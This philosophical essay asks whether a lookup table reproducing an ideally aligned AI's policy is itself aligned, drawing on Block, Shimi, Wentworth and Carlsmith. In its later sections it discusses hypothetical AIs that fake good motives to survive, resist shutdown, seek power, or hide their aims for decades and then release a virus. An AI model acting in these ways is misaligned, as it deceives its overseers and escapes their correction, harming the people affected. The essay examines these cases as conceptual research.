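# Would a lookup table that always behaves well be an aligned AI?

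## Block's machine and what it was meant to show

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that behave as people want, or that pursue the aims people want them to pursue. The two descriptions usually fit the same systems, because a system with the right aims tends to behave well. But an imagined lookup table would fit only the first. A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with a fixed output, so it responds by retrieval alone. Suppose that for every possible history of inputs, the table holds the response an ideally aligned AI would give. The table has no goals and does no reasoning. Is it aligned? Is having the right goals part of what alignment is, or do goals matter only because they help people predict what a system will do?

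The thought experiment adapts an older one about intelligence, which the philosopher Ned Block developed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) traces the idea to a casual remark made in 1956 by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, but credits Block with the first thorough analysis. McCarthy and his co-author Claude Shannon already thought that a definition of thinking for machines would have to mention how the machine arrives at its responses. Philosophers now often call the machine "Blockhead", a name that Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, traces to a 1993 work by Frank Jackson.

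### Behaviorism and the Turing test

Block's target was analytical behaviorism, a theory about the meaning of mental words. The entry *Behaviorism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this theory from the program of psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who sought to explain what people and animals do by their surroundings and history of learning. According to analytical behaviorism, to believe that one has a dental appointment at two o'clock is to have a family of tendencies, such as a tendency to turn up at the dentist's at two. On this view, the belief is not an inner state that causes one to turn up.

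These tendencies are dispositions, which are facts about what something would do given certain inputs, whether or not it ever receives them. A glass is brittle even if nobody drops it. Gilbert Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is a leading statement of the view, held that brittleness is just the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. He thought of mental states the same way.

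The behaviorist account of intelligence grew out of a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part. In the now familiar version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed period, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. "Intelligence" in this debate means only the possession of thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

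If we define a thing as intelligent if and only if it passes the test, the test can't be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed was merely lucky. A behaviorist can avoid this by identifying intelligence with a disposition to pass. A single pass or failure is then only evidence about whether the machine is intelligent, just as dropping a glass once gives only evidence of how brittle it is.

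Judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, two hundred lines long in one version, imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words, so a sentence containing "father" draws a stock reply about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. At a contest in Boston in 1991, where Block served as a referee, five of ten judges took a variant of the program for a human. A sharp judge can make the opposite mistake and mark down an intelligent machine for its machinelike style. Requiring judges who are good at thinking wouldn't help, because the definition would then rely on the notion of thinking, which it was supposed to explain.

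Block therefore removes the judge and concedes a lot to his opponents by letting them assume that someone can define, in purely behavioral terms, what makes a series of replies "sensible" given the remarks that came before. Conversational intelligence then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must therefore be able to reply sensibly to everything its partner might have typed, not just to what its partner did type.

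### Why Block needed a new example

Block regarded existing philosophical arguments against behaviorism as decisive for states such as pain, belief and desire. One of them, due to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, uses the example of someone who wants an ice cream cone. She will take one she is offered only if she knows that it is a cone and has no stronger wish to avoid owing a favor. Her desire disposes her to act in different ways depending on what else she believes and wants, so a behavioral definition of one mental state has to mention others.

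This leads to the case of the perfect actor. If behavior springs from a whole group of mental states, different groups may produce the same behavior. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves never to wince or groan. He also imagined "super-super-spartans", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word, so their behavior would not reveal even agony. Putnam concluded that no statement about behavior follows from the bare statement that someone is in pain. We can also imagine people who feel no pain but behave exactly as if they did. The disposition to wince and groan is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

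Only half of this works for intelligence. An intelligent machine might believe that acting intelligently is against its interest, and so have no disposition to reply sensibly, which shows that the disposition is not necessary for intelligence. To show that it is not sufficient, one would need an unintelligent system with an overwhelming desire to appear intelligent, which kept up the pretence whatever anyone typed. Block grants that this looks impossible, since it seems that anything that good at pretending to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. Turing had asked only for sufficiency. He conceded that a machine might think in its own way and do badly at the imitation game, but saw no problem with that as long as some machine did well.

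Block then strengthens the behaviorist's position again, by replacing dispositions with capacities. To a first approximation, he writes, a disposition amounts to a set of conditionals, perhaps an infinite one, linking inputs to outputs:

- If input *i*₁ occurs, the system emits output *o*₁.
- If input *i*₂ occurs, the system emits output *o*₂.
- And so on.

The conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states:

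- If the system is in state *s*ₐ and input *i*ₐ occurs, the system emits output *o*ₐ.
- If the system is in state *s*ᵦ and input *i*ᵦ occurs, the system emits output *o*ᵦ.
- And so on.

In a person these states would include beliefs, desires and working sense organs and muscles, while in a machine they might include only intact fuses. A behaviorist can describe them in physiological terms to keep mental words out of the definition. A paralyzed person has the capacity to reply sensibly without the disposition, and so does a clever person who has decided to play dumb. Block admits that the lists are a rough device, because someone who ascribes a capacity hardly commits himself to infinitely many specific conditionals. But they are good enough to state the improved definition, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever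 series of remarks comes along. Intelligent beings who can't reply, or who choose to play dumb, are no longer counterexamples, and an unintelligent system that satisfies the definition still seems hard to conceive.

### The string-searching machine

A set of input-output conditionals is an abstract description of a system. Block's counterexample is, in effect, a machine that contains very little besides that description.

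Block starts with every string of sentences that a human typist could type in an hour or less. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words, and even of typable letter strings, but far too many for any real machine to hold. He then keeps only the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party, say the second to speak, always makes sense. The standard is loose, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply to an opening request for nonsense. A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all these strings. Block suggests that they would do best to simulate a definite person, such as his Aunt Bertha, brought to the teletype by her nephew to answer silly questions.

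The judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches its list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one of them, and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

In a variant, the programmers write a tree. Under each possible opening remark they put one reply, under that reply every response the judge might make, and under each response one further reply. In Block's later retelling, where the aunt is called Bubbles, the judge types "Explain general relativity" and the stored answer is "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The tree always gives the same reply to the same preceding conversation, which makes it more like the aligned table than the first version is. McDermott adds that the entries need timings as well as words, because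 a judge would soon become suspicious of an aunt who could divide 40,803 by 203 without a pause.

Block restricts the machine to typed conversation only for convenience. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses of limited resolution, such as a Martian whose eyes send its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many such series of a given length are possible, and the same reasoning applies to the other senses and to the movements of the body. Programmers could therefore in principle catalogue every course of stimulation, as they catalogued every conversation, and build a robot that used lookup alone to act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. An argument about alignment needs this extension because the AI systems that worry people act as well as talk.

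The machine meets the neo-Turing definition because it can respond sensibly to anything anyone types. Yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", or, in the later version, of a jukebox. Programmers thought of all its witty remarks in advance, but his judgment does not depend on this. He writes in a note that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, because its information processing would be just as elementary.

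The example works where the perfect actor failed because the machine has no desires or beliefs, so it is not, strictly, acting. Pretending requires a desire to seem different from what one is and some idea of how to do it, and a being with such states already thinks a little. Block illustrates this with a dull man with a photographic memory who recites the lines of brilliant philosophers to impress people. If the man wants to appear clever and believes that memorizing will achieve this, he is intelligent in the thin sense.

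Block concludes that psychologism is true, by which he means that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be identical in their actual and possible behavior, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other have no intelligence at all. He concedes that his example falls slightly short of showing this, because he has described a machine that replies sensibly but has not shown that it could duplicate a real person's responses. He thinks this gap is harmless because the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The aligned table depends on this stronger version of the machine, because its entries have to match the responses of one particular ideal agent.

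### How much the argument establishes

Block's psychologism allows intelligent things to work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists on both planets then find that Martian minds use quite different mechanisms from human ones. Block writes that denying the Martians intelligence on that ground would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out only one kind of processing, simple retrieval from an enormous memory.

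Block says almost nothing about what intelligence does require. He says the machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could add more. He argues that we can reject a definition of intelligence without having a better one, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive. He also doesn't expect to find a single defect shared by all unintelligent systems that behave well. He describes a computer that reproduces a person's behavior by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. He suspects that this computer is unintelligent too, even though it performs a vast amount of computation and stores no conversations, but he admits that he has not made the case.

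Block's argument still allows behavior to be evidence of intelligence. He accepts that people normally find out whether something is intelligent by seeing what it can do, and denies only that the ability and the intelligence are the same thing. Turing may never have thought they were the same. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *The Turing Test* interprets his test as one that raises the probability that a machine is intelligent, and McDermott doubts that Turing meant to define intelligence at all. A machine that is only logically possible is a much weaker objection to a claim about probability than to a definition.

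The toaster verdict is an intuition. McDermott thinks almost everyone who hears the argument shares it, but he does not. He argues that an automatic procedure could convert a computational model of a human mind into an equivalent table, and that anyone who grants mental states to the model should also grant them to the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more cautiously that the machine does process information, and that this, combined with its behavior, might give it some level of intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behavior is enough to show this, without looking inside. If that is right, behaviorism survives, because the machine never matched the behavior of an intelligent speaker.

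The example is still in use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses Blockhead to ask what the fluent answers of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reveal about its intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts a number on Block's verdict that his machine has the intelligence of a toaster. It gives a table of *m* entries with *b* bits in each an "intelligence density" of log₂ *m* / (*mb*), which approaches zero as the table grows, however convincing the outputs are. The denominator counts what the system has to store, so the measure is psychologistic in Block's sense, meaning that it depends on the inside of the system as well as on its replies.

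### From intelligence to alignment

Faking intelligence perfectly would seem to require intelligence, but an agent could fake good motives perfectly without having them. An agent that cared only about its own survival might behave well in every possible situation because it judged, each time, that misbehaving would not benefit it. Anyone who thinks alignment depends on motives can use that agent as a counterexample to a purely behavioral definition, without needing the table. The table is a stranger case because it has no motives behind its behavior, good or bad.

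Everyone in Block's debate agreed that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is a property of minds, so a reader convinced that nothing in the machine amounts to thinking had no further question to ask. There is no such agreement about alignment. Some words of praise for conduct, such as "loyal", describe a mind, and a device that merely emitted loyal-sounding sentences would not be loyal. Others, such as "safe", can describe a bridge, whose lack of thoughts has no bearing on whether it will stand. If "aligned" is a word like "loyal", Block's reasoning about the toaster should apply to the aligned table with little change. If it is a word like "safe", one can accept Block's whole argument, agree that the table has no mind, and still call it aligned.

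## How the aligned table would be built

The table would contain what AI researchers call an agent's function, or policy, which pairs every sequence of inputs the agent might receive with an action. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, distinguishes this function from the agent's program, which runs inside the machine and produces the actions. Very different programs can produce the same actions.

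The aligned table copies the policy of a reference agent, an imagined, ideally aligned AI. The program that uses the table is the simplest in Russell and Norvig's chapter. When an input arrives, the program adds it to a list of all the inputs so far, looks up the action stored under that list, and carries it out. The list is the only part of the machine that changes.

### Inputs, histories and entries

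Like the lookup robot that Block imagined, the table needs finitely many types of input. An AI that receives digital files already meets this requirement, because cameras and microphones record continuous quantities such as brightness as rounded numbers. The table also needs an input that means "nothing arrived this second" if it is to act unprompted, for instance by calling for help when a user stops answering.

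The key to each entry is the whole history of inputs. Russell and Norvig describe a wasp whose behavior shows why. The female sphex drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow and goes in to check the burrow before pulling the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of interruptions. A table with only the present scene as its key would have the same flaw, because the thirtieth interruption looks just like the first. With the full history as the key, the thirtieth interruption can have its own entry.

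The key doesn't need to include the machine's past actions. McDermott points out that if each history has a single stored reply, the inputs alone determine everything the machine has done so far.

Each entry holds what the reference agent would do after that history, which is not always what turns out best. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls off a passing airliner. He was unlucky, but crossing was not irrational. Similarly, an ideally aligned agent might recommend the wrong medicine because someone had falsified a lab report, and the table would contain the same mistake. All the entries should also come from one agent. Two equally well-meaning agents might make different promises, and a table that mixed their responses could make one agent's promise and later break it by following the other's plans.

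In *PHIL/AI*, a 1997 mailing-list post, Hal Finney describes filling such a table by running every possible conversation through a computer program and recording its output. Programmers do this on a small scale. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions a program that could work out all 10,000 products of two numbers between 1 and 100 in advance and then look them up. The aligned table would store the reference agent's outputs instead of products. Russell and Norvig object that the designer of a table-driven agent has no guidance on what to put in the entries. The thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that the reference agent exists, much as Block assumed that someone could define a "sensible" reply.

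### A table with 84 entries

Suppose that a user can make only four requests: summarize a certain report, email the result to a manager, break into a neighbor's bank account, or shut down. A session lasts three turns. There are 4 possible histories after one turn, 4 × 4 = 16 after two, and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 after three, so the table needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 entries. Here are some of them:

| Requests so far | Stored response |
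|---|---|
| Summarize | Write the summary |
| Email | Ask what to send |
| Summarize, email | Send the summary |
| Break in | Refuse |
| Summarize, email, break in | Refuse |
| Summarize, shut down | Stop |
| Shut down, summarize | Do nothing |
| Shut down, break in, email | Do nothing |

The request to email appears with three different responses, because the right response depends on what came before. A table with one response per request would need only four entries, but its response to the email request would be the same whether or not there was a summary to send. It would also go back to work if someone asked for a summary after ordering it to shut down. In the full table, 32 of the 84 entries come after an order to shut down, and the stored response in each is to do nothing.

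The aligned table's good behavior comes entirely from the responses in its right-hand column. The program that looks up these responses would work equally well with a vicious table. Someone could replace "Refuse" with "Transfer the money" and "Stop" with "Copy the software to another computer" without changing the program. Even with only two candidate responses for each entry, there would be 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵, ways to fill the column.

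### How large the full table would be

If *P* is the set of possible inputs and *T* is the number of inputs the system receives in its lifetime, the table needs

|*P*| + |*P*|² + … + |*P*|ᵀ

entries. In the example, |*P*| is 4 and *T* is 3. With the same four requests, ten turns would take 1,398,100 entries and twenty turns about 1.5 trillion.

Real language offers far more than four choices. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Yudkowsky's smaller example has twenty remarks of ten words each in Basic English, a simplified English of 850 words, which gives 850²⁰⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵, possible strings.

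Both figures include the machine's remarks as well as the other party's. If the keys contain only the other party's remarks, as McDermott suggests, Block's figure falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰ and Yudkowsky's to about 10²⁹³. Neither table would fit in the observable universe, which Russell and Norvig say has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Today's language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text. Video would require far more entries. In Russell and Norvig's example of an automated taxi with one camera that delivers about 27 megabytes a second, the number of entries for an hour's driving has roughly 250 billion digits. Stuart Shieber calculates in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that, given the physical limits on storing and moving information,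 a memorizing machine could survive no more than a few seconds of a Turing test.

### Tables that people have built

People build complete tables for small worlds. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty or holds an X or an O, so a table of best moves needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, and fewer if it leaves out positions that can't arise in play.

Chess players use much larger tables, called endgame tablebases, which cover positions with only a few pieces left on the board. Complete tables exist for positions with seven pieces. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ such legal positions, according to *Op1*, an announcement from the charity that runs the chess site Lichess. The tables' makers work backwards from checkmate, finding the positions from which a player can force it, then the positions from which a player can force one of those, and so on. They don't need to consult an expert player,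 because the rules of chess determine what counts as a win. No such rule determines what an aligned AI should do, so the aligned table needs a reference agent.

There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, and Lichess does not expect complete tables soon. It has instead put online a partial table of about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions, which takes up 63 tebibytes, or roughly one bit per position after compression. This table covers only 1.3% of eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in real games, because it includes the positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn still block each other's path to promotion. A game starts with eight such pairs, and one often survives until few pieces are left.

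A partial chess table can be much more useful than its coverage suggests, and a player who reaches a position outside it can go back to calculating. A partial version of the aligned table would need another rule for the histories it left out, and that rule would determine how the system behaved in them. A table that covered all the histories users commonly produce would pass nearly any test based on ordinary use, but the first real opportunity to steal a fortune might fall outside it. The thought experiment requires the complete table because the rare cases are the ones that worry people most.

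Real tables can also leave relevant information out of the key. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The new Lichess table gives the distance to checkmate, or to a winning capture or promotion, regardless of how many moves have gone by. Some positions it lists as wins are therefore draws in an actual game, and the site warns users when the rule makes the result uncertain.

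### Tic-tac-toe with the rules reversed

A missing input also explains a contrast between a table and an agent with a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, a method that searches every way the game could end and picks the move with the best result if the opponent always makes the best reply. The other uses a table that lists a move for each position. They play the same moves, yet Shah thinks the first intuitively seems more "goal-driven".

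Then someone reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax player works out the best moves for the new game and still plays perfectly. The table still gives moves for the old game and will lose, Shah writes, "against any opponent with half a brain". He concludes that the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win and the table doesn't. On his account, people who say that an agent has a goal are predicting what it will do in new circumstances.

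But as Shah describes the two players, the minimax player receives the position and the rules, while the table receives only the position. We could add the rules to the table's key, so that each position has one entry for the normal game and another for the reversed game. The table would then need at most 39,366 entries, and it would play both games exactly as the minimax player does. Conversely, if nobody tells the minimax player that the rules have changed, it will keep trying to get three in a row and lose, as the original table does.

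Minimax could also handle rules that the makers of the table never thought of, such as four in a row on a larger board, which is a real advantage over any table that people could build. But a table with an entry for every position and every game description up to, say, a thousand characters long would include games that nobody has invented. There are only finitely many such descriptions, and the makers could go through all the strings of characters without having to think of the games.

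Russell and Norvig give a similar example. A taxi that follows fixed rules about when to turn and when to go straight can reach only one destination, and someone must replace all the rules to send it elsewhere. A taxi that plans its route needs only the new destination. Again, the fixed rules do not take the destination as an input. If the passenger's request is part of the history, a complete table contains the right turns for every destination.

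Shah's example is a good reason not to expect a real table to cope with change, but it does not show that the aligned table would behave differently from its reference agent. If the agent could learn of a rule change, that change would be part of the history, and the table has an entry for it.

### What "every possible situation" has to include

The table has to cover tasks that nobody has set before. If a user asks for a proof that no mathematician has found, and the reference agent could find it, the table contains the proof. The table also has to handle news. Block considers the objection that a machine filled last year could not discuss this year's events. He answers that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for decades, or could reprogram it from time to time. The aligned table needs neither remedy, because news reaches it as input and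 it has an entry for every report it could receive, true or false.

The table can also match an agent that learns. If a patient mentions an allergy to penicillin in the second message, the entries for all later messages can reflect the allergy. The table stays the same, but its responses change because the history used to look them up gets longer.

Two of the situations that matter most for AI safety are attempts to turn a system off and chances to gain power. Shah cites the familiar worry that an AI with the goal of fetching coffee might resist being turned off, because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also expects an agent that pursues some goal over the long term to want power and resources. The aligned table therefore needs entries for a clear order to shut down, a garbled one, an order from an impostor, and a camera image of someone reaching for the plug. It also needs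 entries for an administrator leaving a password on the screen, including cases where this happens only after twenty uneventful years. A single bad response to any of these histories would make it a different table from the one in the thought experiment.

A huge number of entries cover attempts at persuasion. A user might spend forty messages building a case for lying to a third person, and each possible wording of that case is a separate history. The stored responses can't all be refusals, because an ideally aligned agent would change its mind when it heard a good argument or new evidence. Each response has to reflect whether that agent would be persuaded, even by arguments that nobody has made yet.

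The table must also handle random choices. Suppose the reference agent picks shipping containers for inspection at random. If the table stored one fixed choice for each history, a smuggler who had watched another copy of it work through the same history would know which containers would not be inspected. McDermott notes that Block's machine has a similar weakness, since different judges could identify it by comparing their conversations. One solution is to supply a fresh random number with each input and make it part of the key. Each entry is then what the agent would do given that history and that number. The table still pairs each input with a fixed output, but it needs many more entries.

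The table must also have a limit on how long it can run. Block admits that his machine works only for conversations up to some maximum length, but he points out that the same is true of people, who couldn't take a test lasting five hundred years. The simplest choice for the aligned table is a long fixed lifetime, say a century, after which the system switches off. The reference agent should have the same lifetime, because an agent that knows when it will stop may plan differently from one that expects to keep running.

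A situation is a history of inputs, so changes to the table itself do not count as situations. If an engineer rewrites an entry or a disk fault corrupts one, the result is a different table with a different policy, and the original does not determine how the new one will behave. Likewise, the reference agent's policy does not cover what it would do after someone rewired it, though a small change may have very different effects in the two systems. But a message announcing a change is an ordinary input. The table has an entry for a message saying that engineers will rewrite it tonight, and if the reference agent would let them go ahead, so will the table. It also has entries for histories in which someone offers it access to its own storage. If it used that access to alter an entry, its later behavior would depend on the altered table, so the specification is simplest if the table's actions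 cannot affect its storage.

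## The view that the table is aligned because of what it would do

The aligned table and its reference agent give the same response to every history, so they would have the same effects on everyone who dealt with them. On the dispositional view, alignment consists only in what a system would do across possible situations, so if the reference agent is aligned, the table is too.

The case for this view begins with the reasons people want alignment. They fear that AI systems will lie to them, steal from them, resist shutdown or seize power, all of which are behaviors. Suppose a city has to choose between two sealed machines to run its electricity grid, one containing the reference agent and the other the table. Whatever storms, faults, forged orders or attempted bribes occur, the same homes will have power under either machine, and engineers will be able to switch either one off equally easily.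 Any complaint about what one machine did would therefore apply equally to the other.

There is one possible exception. If a user asks the machine whether it thought about her question, the reference agent can truthfully say that it did, but the same answer from the table is false. The falsehood won't lead her to expect the wrong behavior, because the table will do exactly what a thoughtful machine would do. But a man who wants a companion that cares about him gets less from the table than he believes. The dispositional view is strong on the harms that make people worry about AI, but weaker where people value another party's motives for their own sake.

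Under a definition based on goals, a system can be misaligned without making anyone worse off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned "if they are undesirable from a human perspective". The paper points out that a system would then be misaligned if it placed only slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. On the dispositional view, this excess matters only if it would affect the system's behavior, for instance by leading it to give a café owner bad advice about what to stock. If the excess would not affect behavior in any possible history, a defender of the view can argue that it harms no one.

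Good behavior so far doesn't guarantee good behavior in every possible history. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) discusses evidence that a model's behavior during an evaluation can fail to reflect its underlying disposition. This is a good reason to distrust a short test, but it doesn't count against a view that also considers all behavior outside the test. The paper uses "dispositional alignment" differently, to mean internal processes that respond to values and produce behavior for reasons the system represents. The table has no such processes. Even so, the paper grants that a good inner character could not excuse a system that kept causing harm.

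### Shimi's argument about goal-directedness

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 for a behavioral view of a related property, goal-directedness, which is the property of pursuing a goal. He was not asking whether a lookup table is aligned. He wanted to answer two questions that Shah had raised: whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed, and whether making it less so would make it safer. His argument ran as follows:

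1. People want to know how goal-directed a system is so that they can predict other things about it, namely its safety and its competitiveness.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on how the system behaves.
3. Goal-directedness should therefore depend only on behavior as well. Otherwise two systems could behave identically, and so be equally safe, but differ in goal-directedness, which would spoil the prediction.

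Shimi noticed that the last step also assumes that systems with different degrees of goal-directedness differ in safety or competitiveness, which he found plausible. He concluded that a big lookup table and a homunculus, a little person inside the machine who decides on each response, are equally goal-directed if they always behave alike. He credited the philosopher Daniel Dennett with much the same idea.

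"Behavior" here means the whole policy, which nobody can observe in full. Shimi therefore separated defining a property from computing it. We define a bridge's strength by the load it would bear, but engineers calculate it from the steel and the drawings, without loading the bridge until it collapses. Similarly, Shimi proposed to define goal-directedness as if we knew everything the system would do, and then to use its source code or the internals of its neural network to find out what the definition requires. He thought it was a mistake, and one he had made himself, to search the network for the place where the goals are and treat whatever turned up there as the definition.

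The same split applies to alignment. In the table with 84 entries, the two tasks are almost the same, because the entries are the behavior and an inspector could read them all in a few minutes. The full table is far too long to read. A neural network doesn't list its responses, so an inspector has to infer them. If she found a state inside a network that ranked fetching coffee above everything else, she would have good reason to worry about how the network would respond to someone reaching for the plug. On the dispositional view, this state would be evidence of misalignment, but the network would be misaligned only if it would in fact respond badly to someone reaching for the plug, whether or not anyone ever did.

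A defender of the view can therefore be as interested as anyone else in looking inside AI systems. In a comment on Shimi's post, Ngo gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full program searches through possible continuations of the game, but one of its parts, the value network, plays very well without searching. Ngo argued that an observer could hardly tell from the moves alone that the two worked differently, but that knowing this would help predict their play in positions nobody had seen. Shimi could accept this because he regarded internal structure as a way to extrapolate behavior, perhaps more efficiently than by watching the system.

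### Whether goals come before behavior

Ngo's main objection was that nobody meant goal-directedness to determine safety by itself. Two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, for example if one is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. He also predicted that a behavioral definition of anger would repeat the behaviorists' mistakes, since angry people often fantasize about punching someone, and people who are not angry can pretend to be. Shimi replied that if he wanted to know about anger only to predict whether someone would punch him, he would not care whether it was real or a pretence that matched real anger in every possible situation.

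He accepted, though, that his original argument probably failed. He still held the judgment behind it, that two systems with the same behavior should count as equally goal-directed. Ngo doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave the same without thinking in basically the same way, and he warned against drawing lessons about finite systems from an infinite lookup table.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed the inference. If one property helps to predict another, and the second depends only on a system's size, it does not follow that the first depends only on size. For example, whether a car hits the wall in front of it depends only on how it moves, and worn brake pads help to predict how it will move. But nobody would define worn pads as a way of moving. The wear comes before the motion and helps to explain it, and a car with good pads might slide into the wall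 in the same way because its tires were bald. Wentworth argued that goals likewise cause behavior, so defining them in terms of behavior gets the order of explanation backwards.

He also rejected the further assumption Shimi had noticed. He wrote that a misaligned AI that pursues goals is dangerous, but that an AI could also be dangerous without pursuing any, as nuclear weapons are. He thought goal-directedness matters mainly because humans have it. Alignment aims at AI that does what humans want, so the theory has to explain what it means for humans to want things.

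Shimi agreed with every criticism except the one about humans. He still disagreed with people who thought a definition would have to look inside the system, but admitted he had no conclusive argument against them. In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he called his earlier writing confused and denied being a behaviorist, since he was happy to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system based on its behavior. He kept the more modest claim that even a definition based on internal structure would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways, so it would help to know what those behaviors are.

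The objection is much weaker against a behavioral definition of alignment. In the brake analogy, goal-directedness corresponds to the worn pads and safety to stopping before the wall. Shimi's mistake was in how he argued from safety being behavioral to goal-directedness being behavioral. Someone who defines alignment by behavior doesn't need that step, because they treat alignment as being like stopping in time. Wentworth even gave this definition some support when he wrote that behavior is what makes AI dangerous and that goal-directedness is only one possible cause of dangerous behavior.

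The dispositional view has to give up talking about alignment as a cause of good behavior, as people do when they say that a system refused to help with a theft because it is aligned. If alignment is just a disposition to respond well, this explains about as much as saying that a glass broke because it was brittle. The cause of the refusal has to be something else, such as a goal in the reference agent or an entry in the table.

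### Carlsmith's definition and a catastrophic table

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a definition of alignment that looks dispositional but still depends on goals. It calls a system "fully aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behavior in response to any input that the basic physical conditions of the universe allow. Those inputs include a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics. The inputs must also arrive through the channels the designers intended. Rewriting the system's internals doesn't count, just as a soldier's loyalty need not survive every kind of brain surgery. Likewise, an aligned table need not stay aligned if someone rewrites its entries.

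Carlsmith also calls a system "practically aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behavior on the inputs it will in fact receive, and he writes that this is what people ultimately care about. This creates some tension in the case for the dispositional view, because if only effects on the world matter, a terrible response to a history that never occurs does not. Full alignment is then valuable mostly as insurance, since nobody knows in advance which histories will occur. A fully aligned system is safe without anyone having to predict or control its inputs, and Carlsmith regards a system that would harm its makers in some possible circumstances as a red flag.

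*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* classifies Carlsmith's account as one that makes misalignment a property of behavior. But Carlsmith defines "misaligned behavior" as unintended behavior that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with ...". If a system trying to make money on the stock market loses money because of a mistaken forecast, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned.

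The table has no objectives, so nothing it does can arise from faulty ones, and Carlsmith's definition therefore counts it as fully aligned. But the definition also covers tables that behave catastrophically. Suppose an AI conceals its aims for twenty years, waits for an administrator to leave a password on the screen, and then uses it to release an engineered virus. This AI is misaligned by Carlsmith's definition. A lookup table with the same policy would release the same virus at the same moment, yet it would count as fully aligned because it has no objectives. So the definition correctly counts the well-behaved table as aligned, but for a reason unrelated to its good responses.

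Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives. The table makes no plans, so this isn't a mistake in his argument. Someone could also say that the catastrophic table has objectives because it acts as though it had them. It would then be misaligned under the definition, but the aligned table would have objectives too, and the puzzle about a well-behaved system without goals would disappear.

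The case matters outside philosophy because a system may not need goals to cause a disaster. *Alignment as Translation*, a post that Wentworth cited in his reply to Shimi, led to a discussion of an AI that does no explicit optimizing but can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it, perhaps by designing and printing a supervirus. A commenter answered that an undo button could protect people from such an AI, whereas an AI that was optimizing for something might deliberately stop them from pressing it. That is a reasonable expectation for real systems, but a lookup table could also contain the outputs that stop people from pressing the button, since those are responses to inputs too.

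### A definition without the system's objectives

Carlsmith suggests that if the notion of faulty objectives proves too hard to apply, we could stop talking about alignment and look instead at unintended behavior, or just at catastrophic behavior, "whatever its source". The catastrophic table would fail by either standard, but both standards need more work.

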